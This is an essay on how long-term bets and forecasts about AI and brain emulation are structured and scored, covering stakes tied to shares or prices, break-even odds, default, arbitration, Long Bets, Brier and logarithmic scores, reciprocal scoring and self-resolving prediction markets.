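Fox, Sanders and Barnett tied their stakes to shares, so the loser owes whatever a given investment in the S&P 500 is worth at settlement. Caplan agreed to this in his bet with Barnett because, as he explained on Bet On It, $2,000 in cash would be trivial in 2043 if Barnett was right. Indexing the stake to consumer prices would only partly solve that problem, because its purchasing power would stay constant while everyone's income multiplied.

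The next table shows what a stake equal to 1 per cent of average annual income today would be worth twenty years later, as a percentage of average income at that time. In all three cases, consumer prices rise by 3 per cent a year. In the ordinary case, real incomes grow by 1.5 per cent a year and shares quadruple in real value. In the boom, incomes rise tenfold and shares twentyfold. In the collapse, incomes halve and shares lose four fifths of their value.

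| Stake | Ordinary growth | Boom | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed dollars | 0.4% | 0.06% | 1.1% |
| Indexed to consumer prices | 0.7% | 0.1% | 2.0% |
| Held as shares | 3.0% | 2.0% | 0.4% |

A payout tied to shares suits Barnett, who expects to collect in a boom. Karnofsky also wins if world output halves, and he would then be much better off with a payout tied to consumer prices, provided that Caplan could still pay. Shares also might not gain from a boom, because the profits could go to private firms, foreign firms or landowners, or a government could tax them away.

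A bettor who may owe shares can buy them at the start and hold them. Caplan could have bought $2,000 of an index fund in July 2023 and kept it, so he could pay in 2043 regardless of how the market performed.

The wording still needs care. The Sanders bet values the stake from the closing price on 1 July 2023, a Saturday, when the stock exchange was shut. Friday's price is an obvious substitute. Dividends could cause a bigger argument, because neither of Barnett's bets specifies whether the imaginary investor reinvests them. With a dividend yield of 1.5 per cent a year, reinvestment would add about 35 per cent to the debt over twenty years. The Fox bet refers to what an investment in funds "is worth then", which seems to include dividends.

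### Why the odds are not beliefs

Bettors who risk losing *L* to gain *W* break even when their probability of winning, *p*, satisfies *pW* = (1 − *p*)*L*, so

*p* = *L* ÷ (*L* + *W*).

| Bettor | Could lose | Could gain | Stake linked to | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett, against Sanders | $1,000 | $4,000 | An S&P 500 fund | 20% |
| Barnett, against Caplan | $500 | $2,000 | S&P 500 | 20% |
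| Moll's opponents | $60,000 | $240,000 | Consumer prices | 20% |
| Karnofsky, against Caplan | $1,000 | $5,000 | Consumer prices | 16.7% |
| Hanson or Fox | $3,000 | $3,000 | S&P 500 funds | 50% |

It is tempting to conclude that Barnett gives explosive growth a chance of more than 20 per cent and that Caplan gives it less. That follows only if money is worth as much to them in one outcome as in the other. Suppose a dollar is worth *k* times as much to a bettor in the world where he wins as in the world where he loses. He then breaks even when *pkW* = (1 − *p*)*L*, or

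*p* = *L* ÷ (*L* + *kW*).

At 4 to 1 with *k* = 0.25, the winnings are worth only as much to him as the possible loss, so he needs a 50 per cent chance of winning to break even, instead of 20 per cent.

If his opponent's money also loses three quarters of its value in a boom, the $4 the opponent would lose in a boom is worth only $1 to him, while the $1 he would win otherwise keeps its full value. He should take the bet even if he gives the boom a 49 per cent chance. Two people who bet at odds of 4 to 1 may therefore disagree about whether the chance is above or below a half.

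Decision theorists have long known about this problem. *Coherent Decision Analysis with Inseparable Probabilities and Utilities* (1995) finds that the small bets people accept give a distorted picture of their probabilities, because money can be worth more to them in one outcome than in another. *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* adds that a person's other stakes in the event can cause this distortion. A programmer who would lose her job in an AI boom might bet on the boom as insurance. If a dollar would be worth twice as much to her in the boom, she breaks even at 11 per cent.

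The richer the bettor expects to be in the boom, the smaller *k* is. On a common assumption, a dollar matters half as much to someone who is twice as rich, so a *k* of 0.25 means that the bettor would be four times as rich in the boom. The Moll bet pays out after a single year of 15 per cent growth. If the person betting on fast growth were only 15 per cent richer by then, their break-even probability would be 22 per cent, only slightly above 20. The break-even probability would be higher for someone who owned a lot of stock in AI companies.

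Linking the stake to shares can cancel the effect. Suppose Barnett's savings are all in shares and would be worth four times as much in a boom. Each dollar would then be worth a quarter as much to him, but each share would be worth four times as many dollars, so the break-even probability would return to 20 per cent. This holds only under the assumption above. If a dollar instead matters a quarter as much to him when he is twice as rich, then in the boom a dollar is worth a sixteenth as much to him and a share a quarter as much, and the break-even probability is 50 per cent again.

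To break even on his bet, Karnofsky needs a 44 per cent chance of winning if he expects to win only through a boom that makes him four times as rich, but 9 per cent if he expects to win only through a catastrophe that leaves him half as rich. We can therefore infer little about his overall probability of winning from his acceptance of the bet unless he also tells us how he divides that probability between boom and catastrophe.

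This objection applies less to Hanson's bets on emulation. The Fox bet and the Barnett bet both come due only after machines have taken over, so the world will probably be rich whichever kind of machine did it. Money may be worth little to the bettors by then, but about equally little whoever wins, so *k* is close to 1.

People may also bet to make a point or have fun rather than to profit. *Bets as forecasts, bets as probability assessment* notes this, and adds that the public hears about only some bets and that anyone willing to take the other side may know something you don't. It credits Caplan, who had won all 23 of his bets at the time, with choosing opponents who held strong, unrealistic opinions. A reader added that most people can easily afford to lose $20 or $100, so they may knowingly accept bad odds to support their side.

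### Paying in advance

Somebody who bets that the world will end can't collect, so *k* is zero and no odds are good enough. In January 2017 Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, got round this by having Caplan pay first. Caplan sent Yudkowsky $100 by PayPal, and Yudkowsky must pay him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI that humans don't control has ended the world by the start of 2030.

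Yudkowsky's break-even probability depends on the interest rate. If money earns a real return of *r* a year, he breaks even when the $100 equals the present value of what he expects to repay over thirteen years:

100 = (1 − *p*) × 200 ÷ (1 + *r*)¹³.

*p* is 50 per cent at an interest rate of zero, and falls to 35 per cent at a rate of 2 per cent, 17 per cent at 4 per cent, and about zero at 5.5 per cent. Caplan called the wager mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5 per cent, since at that rate he could double his money without betting. The economist Scott Sumner asked how the arrangement differed from any other loan.

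Yudkowsky also warned people not to take the bet as a firm statement of his beliefs. He had lost two large bets in 2016, and he said he wanted to use Caplan's winning streak to save the world.

A prepaid bet puts the whole risk of default on the person who pays first. One reader noted that Yudkowsky's reliability as a borrower was connected to his views on AI, presumably because someone who thinks the world will end soon has little reason to save for 2030. Ted Sanders, apparently the man who later bet against Barnett, commented that the biggest uncertainty was whether the two men or their estates would remember to settle.

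Barnett could have used the same arrangement to be paid while money still mattered to him. With a real interest rate of 3 per cent and a 20 per cent chance of a boom, Caplan would have paid him $100 at the start, and Barnett would have repaid about $226 after twenty years if there had been no boom. Caplan would have had to trust him throughout that time to repay the money.

Long-dated prediction markets tie up money in a similar way. Suppose a contract pays $1 in twenty years if emulations come first, and another pays $1 if they don't. Traders pay up front and earn no interest. A trader who is sure that emulations have a 3 per cent chance of coming first, and who can earn 5 per cent a year elsewhere, would value the second contract at only 37 cents today. If the market price implied a 60 per cent chance for emulations, that contract would cost 40 cents, so she would have no reason to buy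 it and help correct the price. Some markets pay interest or lend traders money to reduce this problem.

### Death, default and the choice of judge

A bet over decades may well outlast one of the bettors. If each of two people has an 80 per cent chance of surviving the term, the chance that both do is 64 per cent. Caplan and Barnett's bet is off if either dies before it is settled. Caplan and Karnofsky agreed that death or incapacity cancels the payment, but their bet will still have an official winner. The prepaid bet passes to the heirs, and whoever inherits most from Yudkowsky has to pay if the inheritance is worth more than $200. The Fox bet doesn't mention death, although Hanson is now in his late sixties.

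Cancelling a bet when either bettor dies doesn't change the odds if death is equally likely whoever is right. In Karnofsky's case it isn't, because a catastrophe that halves world output might well kill one of the bettors. Suppose the chance that both survive is 75 per cent in ordinary times and 45 per cent in a catastrophe. Someone who took Karnofsky's side only to bet on a catastrophe would then need a 25 per cent chance of one to break even, up from 16.7 per cent, before allowing for what money would be worth afterwards.

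Most bettors who live long enough probably pay small debts, because refusing would hurt their reputation more than losing the money would hurt them. Caplan's *My Complete Bet Inventory* lists the wording, date and status of each of his bets, so a default would be easy to notice. When the economist David Balan lost $100 to him over petrol prices, Balan paid and asked Caplan to publish a comment. *I Win My Long-Run Gas Price Bet* quotes Balan as saying he had "kind of 'extra' lost", since he hadn't expected the bet even to be close. He thought another of his losses deserved a caveat, but he didn't contest this one.

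A promise to pay is less reliable when the debt is large. The Moll bet is an "honor commitment", and Ho alone could owe $200,000. It consists of three separate bets between pairs of people, so if Ho couldn't pay, Albanie and Cohen would have no claim on Moll. A debt in shares can also grow larger than the bettors expected. At a real return of 7 per cent a year, the $3,000 that Hanson and Fox each staked would be worth about $88,000 in 2013 money after fifty years.

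A neutral arbiter will decide the Moll bet if the parties disagree about the result or the BEA stops publishing the series, but they haven't chosen one yet. Choosing an arbiter is much easier now, while nobody knows who will need a favourable ruling, than during a dispute, when each side can guess how a candidate would rule. Deadlock would help whichever side was about to lose, and the slow-growth side has four times as much to lose. The parties could avoid this by naming an arbiter and two substitutes now.

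Caplan and Karnofsky named their judges. Caplan rules on his own bet, and if he can't, the job passes to Alex Tabarrok, then Maxwell Tabarrok, then Zixuan Ma, all of whom Caplan picked. The loser must pay and concede publicly within three months of the result becoming "unambiguous", so a judge who finds the evidence unclear can delay payment indefinitely. Karnofsky evidently trusts Caplan, who probably values his reputation for fair dealing more than the $5,000 at stake.

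### The bet on departures from the EU

Most of these difficulties already arose in Caplan's bet with Steyn. Steyn predicted that the EU would soon collapse. Caplan offered him even odds that no member with more than ten million people would leave, and the economist David Henderson took the same bet. The terms required that a country "officially withdraws from the EU before January 1, 2020".

Britain voted to leave the EU in June 2016, and Steyn seemed to claim victory. Caplan replied that he now expected to lose, and that he would pay as soon as Parliament voted for unilateral exit or the EU removed Britain as a member. By November, Caplan (2016) was promising to pay when Britain officially left "and not a minute before", which is much closer to the written terms. In March 2017 Parliament authorised the government to give notice of withdrawal, which arguably met his earlier test but clearly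 did not meet the later one. Bettors who restate their terms partway through a bet can create a dispute that the original wording had avoided.

Britain left on 31 January 2020, a month too late for Steyn to win the bet. Caplan (2020), in *I Win My EU Bet*, says he chose the words "officially withdraws" with this kind of long limbo in mind. He also admits he was lucky, since any of several delays might have been a little shorter. He had spent far too much of the last two years checking the betting odds, and he decided to consider the emotional strain before betting again.

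By the time Steyn conceded that Caplan had won "fair and square", Henderson had already paid. According to Caplan in *Steyn on Our EU Bet*, Steyn had thought he was betting on whether voters would turn against the EU, while Caplan had thought further ahead to the obstacles those voters would face.

Some readers called the result a draw in spirit, because the EU's second-largest economy was about to leave. Others replied to Caplan that the dispute had been about whether the EU would collapse, and that since one departure isn't a collapse, a loss for him would have been a technicality. Both complaints are about the condition the two men had chosen twelve years earlier. Its precise verb and date were enough for two political opponents to agree on who had won. A bet on emulation has no comparable official act to settle it.

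### When the terms stop making sense

Caplan also made a bet with a good void clause. He offered Ben Haller 2 to 1 against Elizabeth Warren becoming president in 2020, and Caplan records that the bet was off if she didn't run. Anyone could check whether she ran, and neither man could influence her decision.

The Fox clause is much broader. Hanson and Fox will cancel the bet if any of four things becomes too hard to determine: whether capable machines are general or human-level, whether they are based on emulations, which devices contain computing power, and which devices control others. If each had an independent 16 per cent chance of becoming too unclear, the bet would have about a 50 per cent chance of being cancelled. In practice the four uncertainties would probably be correlated, which makes a clear result more likely, and the two men have promised to tolerate a little ambiguity.

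When the bet comes due, the clause helps whoever is losing, because a void bet costs nothing. Its effect on the odds beforehand depends on which outcome is more likely to be unclear. Let *v*ₑ be the chance that the bet is void if emulations really come first, and *v*ₐ the chance if other AI does. Hanson breaks even when his probability of emulations coming first is

*p* = (1 − *v*ₐ) ÷ ((1 − *v*ₐ) + (1 − *v*ₑ)).

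If *v*ₑ is 60 per cent and *v*ₐ is 20 per cent, he needs a probability of 67 per cent instead of 50. If the values are swapped, he needs only 33 per cent.

A world with ems is more likely to contain hybrids that nobody can classify, which hurts Hanson. But the first of the four doubts helps him. If people never agree on whether the best models count as general intelligence, a literal reading of the clause would cancel the bet even if every capable machine were the kind Fox bet on.

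Hanson and Fox could fix this by cancelling the bet only if the doubt affects who wins. If experts can't agree on whether machines reached human level in 2045 or 2060, but ordinary AI was far ahead at both dates, Fox should collect. With that change, judges in a transformed world would probably settle the bet more often than cancel it, because most disputes would be about timing. The bet would still be void if hybrids did most of the work, which seems right, since neither man predicted that.

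### Long Bets and resolution councils

Bettors can give the job to an institution, such as Long Bets, which the Long Now Foundation runs, instead of relying on each other's families and friends. According to *The Million Dollar Long Bet*, Stewart Brand and Kevin Kelly founded Long Bets in 2002 to encourage long-term thinking and hold people accountable for their predictions. Business Insider found one prediction on the site that nobody will be able to check for nearly a thousand years.

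The Long Now Foundation's *The Rules of Long Bets* requires a subject that matters to society or science, a term of at least two years, and a written argument from each side. Each bettor donates a stake of at least $200 at the start and names a charity to receive the winnings. The odds are always even, and there are no partial wins. If both bettors are alive and agree on who won, their agreement settles the bet. Otherwise, the foundation decides. If the winner has died and the chosen charity no longer exists, the foundation may pick a similar one.

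These rules cover death, default and the choice of judge, but they require even odds, which excludes nearly every bet in this field. Hanson and Fox could have registered their bet, but Barnett, Karnofsky and Moll couldn't have used their actual odds. Anyone who gives Hanson a 3 per cent chance of winning has no reason to bet on him at even odds.

The arrangement is also expensive, because the foundation keeps half of the growth in the fund. jefftk (2019), in *Long Bets by Confidence Level*, asks how sure a bettor must be for a bet to raise more for charity than simply investing the same money for it. If each side puts in $1 and money grows *x*-fold, the fund grows from 2 to 2*x*. The foundation keeps half of the increase, *x* − 1, and the winner's charity gets *x* + 1. Without the bet, the donor's own dollar would have become *x*, so the bet breaks even at

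*p* = *x* ÷ (*x* + 1).

At a return of 7 per cent a year, a bettor needs to be 60 per cent sure of winning to justify a six-year bet, 75 per cent for sixteen years and 90 per cent for thirty-two. In *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, Gwern makes the more pessimistic assumption that the fund earns only 3 per cent after the foundation's share, while the donor could earn 7 per cent elsewhere. A ten-year bet then requires 73 per cent confidence, and beyond about eighteen years even certainty of winning doesn't justify the bet.

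Gwern counted only 29 registered bets in early 2017, fifteen years after the site opened. The most famous was Warren Buffett's million-dollar bet that an index fund would beat a selection of hedge funds over ten years. The stakes went into a Treasury bond and later into shares of Buffett's company instead of staying in the foundation's fund. In *Long Term Bets*, jefftk suggests a cheaper arrangement in which a friend both sides trust invests the stakes and gives everything to the winner's charity. That would work for a ten-year bet, but over fifty years the friend may die, as may the bettors.

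A foundation or a friend probably lacks the skill to judge whether emulations contribute more to GDP than other AI does. Some forecasters have therefore proposed "resolution councils", permanent panels that would research questions official statistics can't answer and publish a best estimate. For example, a council might estimate how many fewer hours of human work it takes to produce what people produced in 2023, which could require a small research project. Whoever writes the question would state in advance that the council's estimate is final.

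A council could serve hundreds of bets and forecasts, which would spread the cost and give it a reputation to protect. It could also rule on invented cases, such as a brain emulation merged with a language model, before any money depended on them. Several judges make fewer mistakes than one if their errors are independent. If each of three members is wrong 5 per cent of the time, the majority is wrong only 0.7 per cent of the time. That reduction would matter a great deal for a long shot like emulation. The real improvement would be smaller, because a case that confuses one expert will often confuse the others for the same reason.

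Somebody would also need to fund the council for half a century and replace its members, and the companies that build ems or other AI would have an interest in who sat on it. Bettors could name a council as their judge and a method for choosing individual arbitrators as a backup, in case the council closes before their bet comes due.

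## Scoring forecasts that may never resolve

A resolution council can rule only on what has already happened. Many of the people now forecasting whether emulations will come first will be dead before the Barnett trigger fires, if it ever does. They can still publish a probability, since a forecast, unlike a bet, needs no opponent or stake, but nobody can check it against the outcome yet.

### The Brier and logarithmic scores

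A scoring rule converts a probability and an outcome into a number. Glenn Brier proposed the best-known one in 1950 for weather forecasts. His score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Someone who forecasts a 70 per cent chance of rain scores 0.3² = 0.09 if it rains and 0.7² = 0.49 if it stays dry. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. It is 0 for someone who was certain and right, and negative for everyone else, so higher scores are better.

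Both are proper scoring rules, which means that forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is *q* but reports *r*, her expected Brier score is

*q*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *q*)*r*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*r* − *q*)².

She can't change the first term on the right, and the second is smallest when *r* = *q*. Her expected logarithmic score, *q* ln *r* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *r*), is also highest when *r* = *q*. The squaring in Brier's rule matters because, if the score were the plain distance between forecast and outcome, somebody who believed 30 per cent would expect 0.42 from an honest report and a better score, 0.30, from reporting zero.

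A badly designed prize can remove the incentive to report honestly. Suppose a hundred people all think emulations have a 3 per cent chance of coming first, and the organiser pays only the person with the best score. If one person reports zero and the others report 3 per cent, that person has a 97 per cent chance of winning. Lehmann (2024) points out in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* that even when the payment rises linearly with the score, only risk-neutral people do best by being honest.

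The next table shows the scores for two forecasts that emulations will come first. One is 3 per cent, like the Metaculus forecast for Hanson's side of the Barnett bet, and the other is 30 per cent.

| Score | Forecast of 3% | Forecast of 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier, if emulations come first | 0.9409 | 0.4900 |
| Brier, if they don't | 0.0009 | 0.0900 |
| Expected Brier, if 3% is right | 0.0291 | 0.1020 |
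| Expected Brier, if 30% is right | 0.2829 | 0.2100 |
| Logarithmic, if emulations come first | −3.51 | −1.20 |
| Logarithmic, if they don't | −0.03 | −0.36 |

If the true probability is 3 per cent, the forecaster who said 30 per cent will lose by an average of 0.0729, the square of the 0.27 difference between the two forecasts. Luck affects the result much more, because that forecaster will win by 0.45 if the event happens and lose by 0.09 if it doesn't. Even if 30 per cent is exactly right, that forecaster will get the worse score 70 per cent of the time.

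One question is therefore weak evidence of who has more skill. The first forecaster gave a 0.97 probability that emulations would not come first, and the second gave 0.70. If ordinary AI wins, the evidence favours the first forecaster by 0.97 to 0.70, or about 1.4 to 1. Someone who had trusted the two equally should then be 58 per cent confident that the first had the better estimate. Ten independent questions with the same forecasts, all resolving "no", would raise the odds to 26 to 1. But there is only one race between emulations and other AI, and if the two forecasters had given emulations 3 and 5 per cent, it would take about 144 such questions to reach even 20 to 1.

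The choice of rule matters more for very small probabilities. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who says 0.1 per cent when 3 per cent is right raises her expected penalty by less than 0.001, so she has almost no reason to distinguish the two. Under the logarithmic score, she raises it by 0.07, and if she had forecast zero and emulations won, the penalty would be infinite. *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022) suggests logarithmic scoring for rare disasters because it heavily penalises forecasters who miss them. But if the judge is fallible, one mistaken ruling could ruin the record of a forecaster who was right.

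### Conditional questions

A forecaster can answer the narrower question of whether emulations will be contributing more to GDP than other AI if the Barnett trigger fires by 2060. If the trigger has a 20 per cent chance of firing by then, there is an 80 per cent chance that nobody will ever score the answer.

Forecasters still do best under these terms by reporting their true beliefs. Multiplying every score by a constant leaves a proper scoring rule proper, and the chance of scoring acts as such a constant. Lehmann suggests that researchers could collect forecasts on whether ten studies will replicate, then repeat and score just one of them. But a lower chance of scoring weakens the incentive to work on a forecast. If an organiser pays $1,000 for each point of Brier score, moving from 30 per cent to a correct 3 per cent raises the expected payment by $73 on a question that is sure to be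 scored, and by less than $15 on one with a 20 per cent chance of being scored.

The chance of scoring also has to be the same whichever technology wins. Suppose a judge can score the question 80 per cent of the time if ordinary AI comes first but only 40 per cent of the time if emulations do, because hybrids make the result too unclear. A forecaster who believes 30 per cent then gets her best expected score by reporting

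(0.3 × 0.4) ÷ (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.8),

or about 18 per cent. Lehmann gives an extreme case of this problem. An employee who will collect a bonus only if the firm survives has every reason to report that it can't go bankrupt.

A deadline also affects which futures get scored. Participation is most likely to collapse by 2060 if ordinary AI has advanced quickly, which is also when emulation is least likely to have caught up. A forecaster might reasonably give emulation a 3 per cent chance of coming first if the trigger fires by 2060 and a 20 per cent chance if it fires later. If she is sure the trigger will fire eventually, and gives it a 20 per cent chance of firing by 2060, her overall probability for emulation is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 20, or 16.6 per cent. Reading her 3 per cent forecast as her view of the whole race would greatly understate emulation's chances as she sees them. If she is right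 about the slower futures, she will get no credit for it by 2060.

Conditional forecasts also don't measure a policy's effect. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, give the example of a rule requiring face masks. Governments are more likely to impose one when many people are dying, so a forecaster could predict more deaths with the rule than without it and still believe that masks save lives. Similarly, a forecast for emulation "if Congress pays for a human brain scan" reflects whatever scientific success would have persuaded Congress to pay.

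### Date forecasts before the event

Many forecasters give a probability distribution over dates instead of a yes or no. Until the event happens, such a forecast is censored, meaning that the scorer knows only that the event hasn't happened yet. If a forecaster gave probability *F* to the event happening by now and it hasn't, her logarithmic score so far is ln(1 − *F*).

Suppose two people in 2016 forecast when the first human emulation would run. The first gave a 30 per cent chance that it would exist by now, and the second gave 5 per cent. It doesn't exist, so the first scores ln 0.70, or −0.36, and the second scores ln 0.95, or −0.05. The evidence favours the second by 0.95 to 0.70, or about 1.4 to 1. An enthusiast who gave 90 per cent would score ln 0.10, or −2.30, and would be behind the second by 9.5 to 1.

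Scores like these can identify forecasters who expected a technology far too soon, but they don't measure the accuracy of forecasts for later dates. Two forecasters who both gave a 5 per cent chance of an em by now have the same score, even if one expects an em around 2045 and the other thinks nobody will ever build one. A forecaster who gave no chance has a perfect score until an em arrives, so sceptics will lead any ranking that organisers publish before then.

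Scoring more often doesn't help. A 30 per cent chance over ten years is equivalent to a steady 3.5 per cent a year. If the event doesn't happen, ten annual scores of ln 0.965 add up to −0.36, the same as a single score of ln 0.7 at the end.

### Short-run proxy questions

Forecasters can instead answer questions that will resolve within a few years and that bear on the distant one. One example is whether anyone will emulate a whole mouse brain by 2040. Suppose this has a 90 per cent chance of happening if emulations are going to come first and a 20 per cent chance if they aren't. If the probability that emulations come first starts at 3 per cent, a success would raise it to 12 per cent and a failure would lower it to 0.4 per cent. Labour force participation in 2030 would be a much worse proxy, because it will probably be about the same whichever technology later comes first.

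*We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts*, a 2026 essay, says that a usable question must have an answer anyone can check and a data series that will continue in the same form. The quantity should be too big for a trader to manipulate, and people have to care enough to trade. The essay recommends contracts on employment and wages in particular occupations one, two and five years ahead, with AI companies or donors paying traders to get the markets started. It also suggests comparing these with contracts on AI capabilities. If traders expect capabilities to rise quickly and employment to change slowly, the difference indicates how long they think firms will take to use the technology.

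The essay's first condition excludes any question about what AI has "caused", and by that standard it also excludes the Barnett bet's attribution rule.

Even "short-run" feedback can be slow. Metaculus launched a labour tournament in 2026 with 93 questions on jobs, wages and the use of AI. Forecasters will share $10,000 in 2031 for questions that close by the end of 2030, and $20,000 in 2036 for later ones.

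Easily measured proxies may have little to do with the event people care about, as Barnett and Besiroglu found with their seven milestones. Emulation also has so few researchers that a single large grant, or its cancellation, could decide whether they scan a mouse brain by 2040. The result would then reflect a donor's interests more than how hard the science is.

### Reciprocal scoring

Karger and colleagues proposed a scoring method that needs no outcome. The organiser recruits forecasters with good track records and divides them into two groups that can't communicate. Each forecaster predicts the other group's median forecast, and closer predictions earn larger prizes. If each group expects the other to work hard and answer sensibly, the best way to predict its median is to research the question and estimate the truth.

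The researchers tested this in June 2021 on 1,284 people recruited online, who forecast ten quantities, such as oil prices, the weather and Covid-19 cases, about 25 days ahead. They told one group that the five people closest to the actual results would win $100 each. They told a second group that the prizes would go to the five people closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a control group that the winners would be drawn at random. The next table gives each group's median error, measured in standard deviations from the control group's average, so lower is better.

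| Group | Error of the central forecast | Error of the full range |
|---|---|---|
| Control | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Scored against the outcome | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Scored against the superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| The 17 superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

On the central forecasts, predicting the superforecasters' forecasts worked as well as predicting the outcome. On the full range of possible values, it did slightly worse, and the difference was statistically significant. Both scored groups spent a few minutes longer on the survey than the control group.

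This is good evidence that the method can motivate people, but the experiment differed in an important way from the proposal, in which two similar groups predict each other. Lehmann notes that the participants were instead ordinary people predicting an expert panel. The panel was itself trying to predict the real outcome, so they had good reason to treat its answers as close to the truth. Two groups of experts who will never learn the answer have less reason to treat each other's answers that way. In a second study, two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how various policies would change American Covid-19 deaths. Their medians were fairly similar, but this doesn't prove that either team was right.

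Karger and colleagues discuss several ways the method can fail. Forecasters might be lazy and all settle on an obvious number, or friends on opposite teams might share their answers. A forecaster might also ignore useful information because she doubts that the other team has it. They propose large teams to address this last problem. If each of 50 people has an independent 10 per cent chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that the whole team misses it is only 0.5 per cent.

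Large teams don't help a forecaster who draws a different conclusion from the same information as everyone else. Suppose Hanson believed that emulations had a 30 per cent chance and expected the other group's median to be 3 per cent. If the penalty were the squared distance from that median, he would expect a certain penalty of 0.0729 for answering honestly and none for reporting 3 per cent. The penalty would stand even if he turned out to be right about emulation. The method is a sensible way to find out what careful people think, but it is a poor way to reward anyone who disagrees with them for good reasons.

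A similar method scores each person against the average of everyone's forecasts. According to Lehmann, a 2025 study by Atanasov and colleagues found that, compared with no incentive, this method improved forecasts of unlikely events about as much as the Brier score did. That is encouraging for a question where the probability may be around 3 per cent.

### Self-resolving markets

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) applies a similar idea to a market. Traders arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts and add their own. After each forecast, the market has a small, fixed chance of closing. When it closes, the organiser treats the last forecast as the truth and pays earlier traders according to how far they moved the market towards it. A contract on emulation that would normally pay $1 or nothing would pay 5 cents if the last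 forecast was 5 per cent.

The last few traders get a flat fee, because someone near the end could profit by misleading the final forecaster. In one example, a trader believes the probability is 49 per cent but reports 99. If the next trader trusts her and happens to be the last, the lie improves her score from −0.69 to −0.06. With enough other traders in between, each bringing new information, the lie has less effect and an honest report scores better. An organiser who wants an average of 50 scored traders and 10 on flat fees would give the market a 1 in 60 chance of closing after each forecast.

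Srinivasan and colleagues prove that traders can do no better than tell the truth if everyone else does too. The proof assumes that traders start from the same beliefs, reason perfectly and hold independent pieces of evidence. But people who forecast emulation start from very different beliefs, which is why they bet against each other, and they mostly read the same few books, blogs and reports. If the market's first fifty traders all relied on *The Age of Em*, the organiser would have only one independent piece of evidence.

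All the traders could also repeat the same number, but in this design they would earn nothing by doing so, which makes honest trading more attractive than it was under some earlier schemes. Srinivasan and colleagues had not tested the market with real people, and they call such tests the most important next step.

Earlier schemes for rewarding honesty when the truth is unknown have had discouraging results. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 of them and concluded that nobody should yet rely on them in science, policy or business. In one experiment, people who played repeatedly soon learned to coordinate on false reports that paid more, while people on a flat fee told the truth more often. Another study tried one of these schemes for long-term forecasting, but its participants did worse than random guessing.

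A much simpler approach, and the one with the best evidence, is to tell people that honest answers will earn them the most, without explaining how. In one study, people asked hypothetically said they would donate 77 per cent of their earnings. Those given this assurance said 47 per cent, close to the 44 per cent that people gave when the money was real. But the assurance may be untrue, and experienced forecasters would probably ask to see the formula.

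### Judging the reasoning

An organiser can also reward the reasoning behind a forecast. Metaculus set aside $5,000 of its labour prizes for the eight people who write the most and best comments, and it judges the comments on their reasoning, whether or not the forecast turns out to be right. This at least pays people within months. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose asking skilled forecasters to rate how insightful an explanation is, and how much the answer to a proposed short-run question would help them forecast the long-run one.

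A good argument can still lead to a bad forecast. Hanson's case for emulation was original and carefully reasoned, and a panel in 2016 might well have given it a prize. Judges also tend to rate an argument highly when they already agree with its conclusion.

A forecaster's consistency is easier to check than their insight. The probabilities that emulations come first, that other AI comes first and that neither ever takes over must add up to 100 per cent. The probability a person gives for something happening by 2060 can't be lower than the one they give for 2050. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) adds a test of how people accumulate risk. With an independent 1 per cent chance of nuclear war each year, the chance of at least one war in a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63.4 per cent. Some people add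 up the yearly risks and get 100 per cent, while others average them and get 1 per cent.

Researchers who train language models to forecast also use consistency tests on long-range questions, and have found that training on short-run questions makes the long-range forecasts more consistent. But consistent forecasts can still be wrong, since forecasts of 3 and 30 per cent for emulation both pass every test above. An inconsistent forecaster's errors can even offset each other, for example if she sets the risk much too high for the first five years and then barely raises it for the next twenty.

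### Forecasts made 25 years ahead

Some long-range forecasts have already resolved. In 1988 and 1997 Tetlock asked specialists and well-informed generalists how likely particular countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers, with a test explosion as proof, within 5, 10 and 25 years. He asked similar questions about changes to national borders. The last of these questions resolved in 2022. Tetlock and colleagues chose these subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, because both change slowly, with changes in 5 to 25 per cent of cases over 25 years.

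They measured accuracy by how well people ranked the countries. On the nuclear questions, the measure is the probability that a randomly chosen country that went nuclear had received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen country that didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The next table's results come from their follow-up article, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*.

| Subject | Forecasters | 5 years ahead | 25 years ahead |
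|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Specialists | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Nuclear weapons | Generalists | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Border changes | Both groups | 0.86 | 0.75 |

Specialists on nuclear weapons were almost as accurate over 25 years as over five. On average they gave India, Pakistan and North Korea a 71 to 75 per cent chance of declaring themselves nuclear powers within 25 years, and all three did. Generalists gave them 51 to 54 per cent. For twelve countries less likely to do so, specialists averaged 4 per cent and generalists 8. Specialists had no advantage in forecasts about borders, where both groups became less accurate as the period lengthened.

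One explanation, from the political scientist Daniel Treisman, is that expertise helps when the causes of an event are fairly regular but not obvious. A country needs certain technology and motives to build a bomb, and an expert can check for both, but borders change for varied local reasons. Emulation is probably somewhere in between, since its technical steps are well defined but its funding and competition with other AI are not.

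Even the nuclear result depends partly on luck. The specialists gave Iran a 52 per cent chance of going nuclear, while the generalists gave it 46 per cent. Tetlock and colleagues think the specialists would have stayed ahead if Iran alone had gone nuclear, but not if other countries in the region had then followed.

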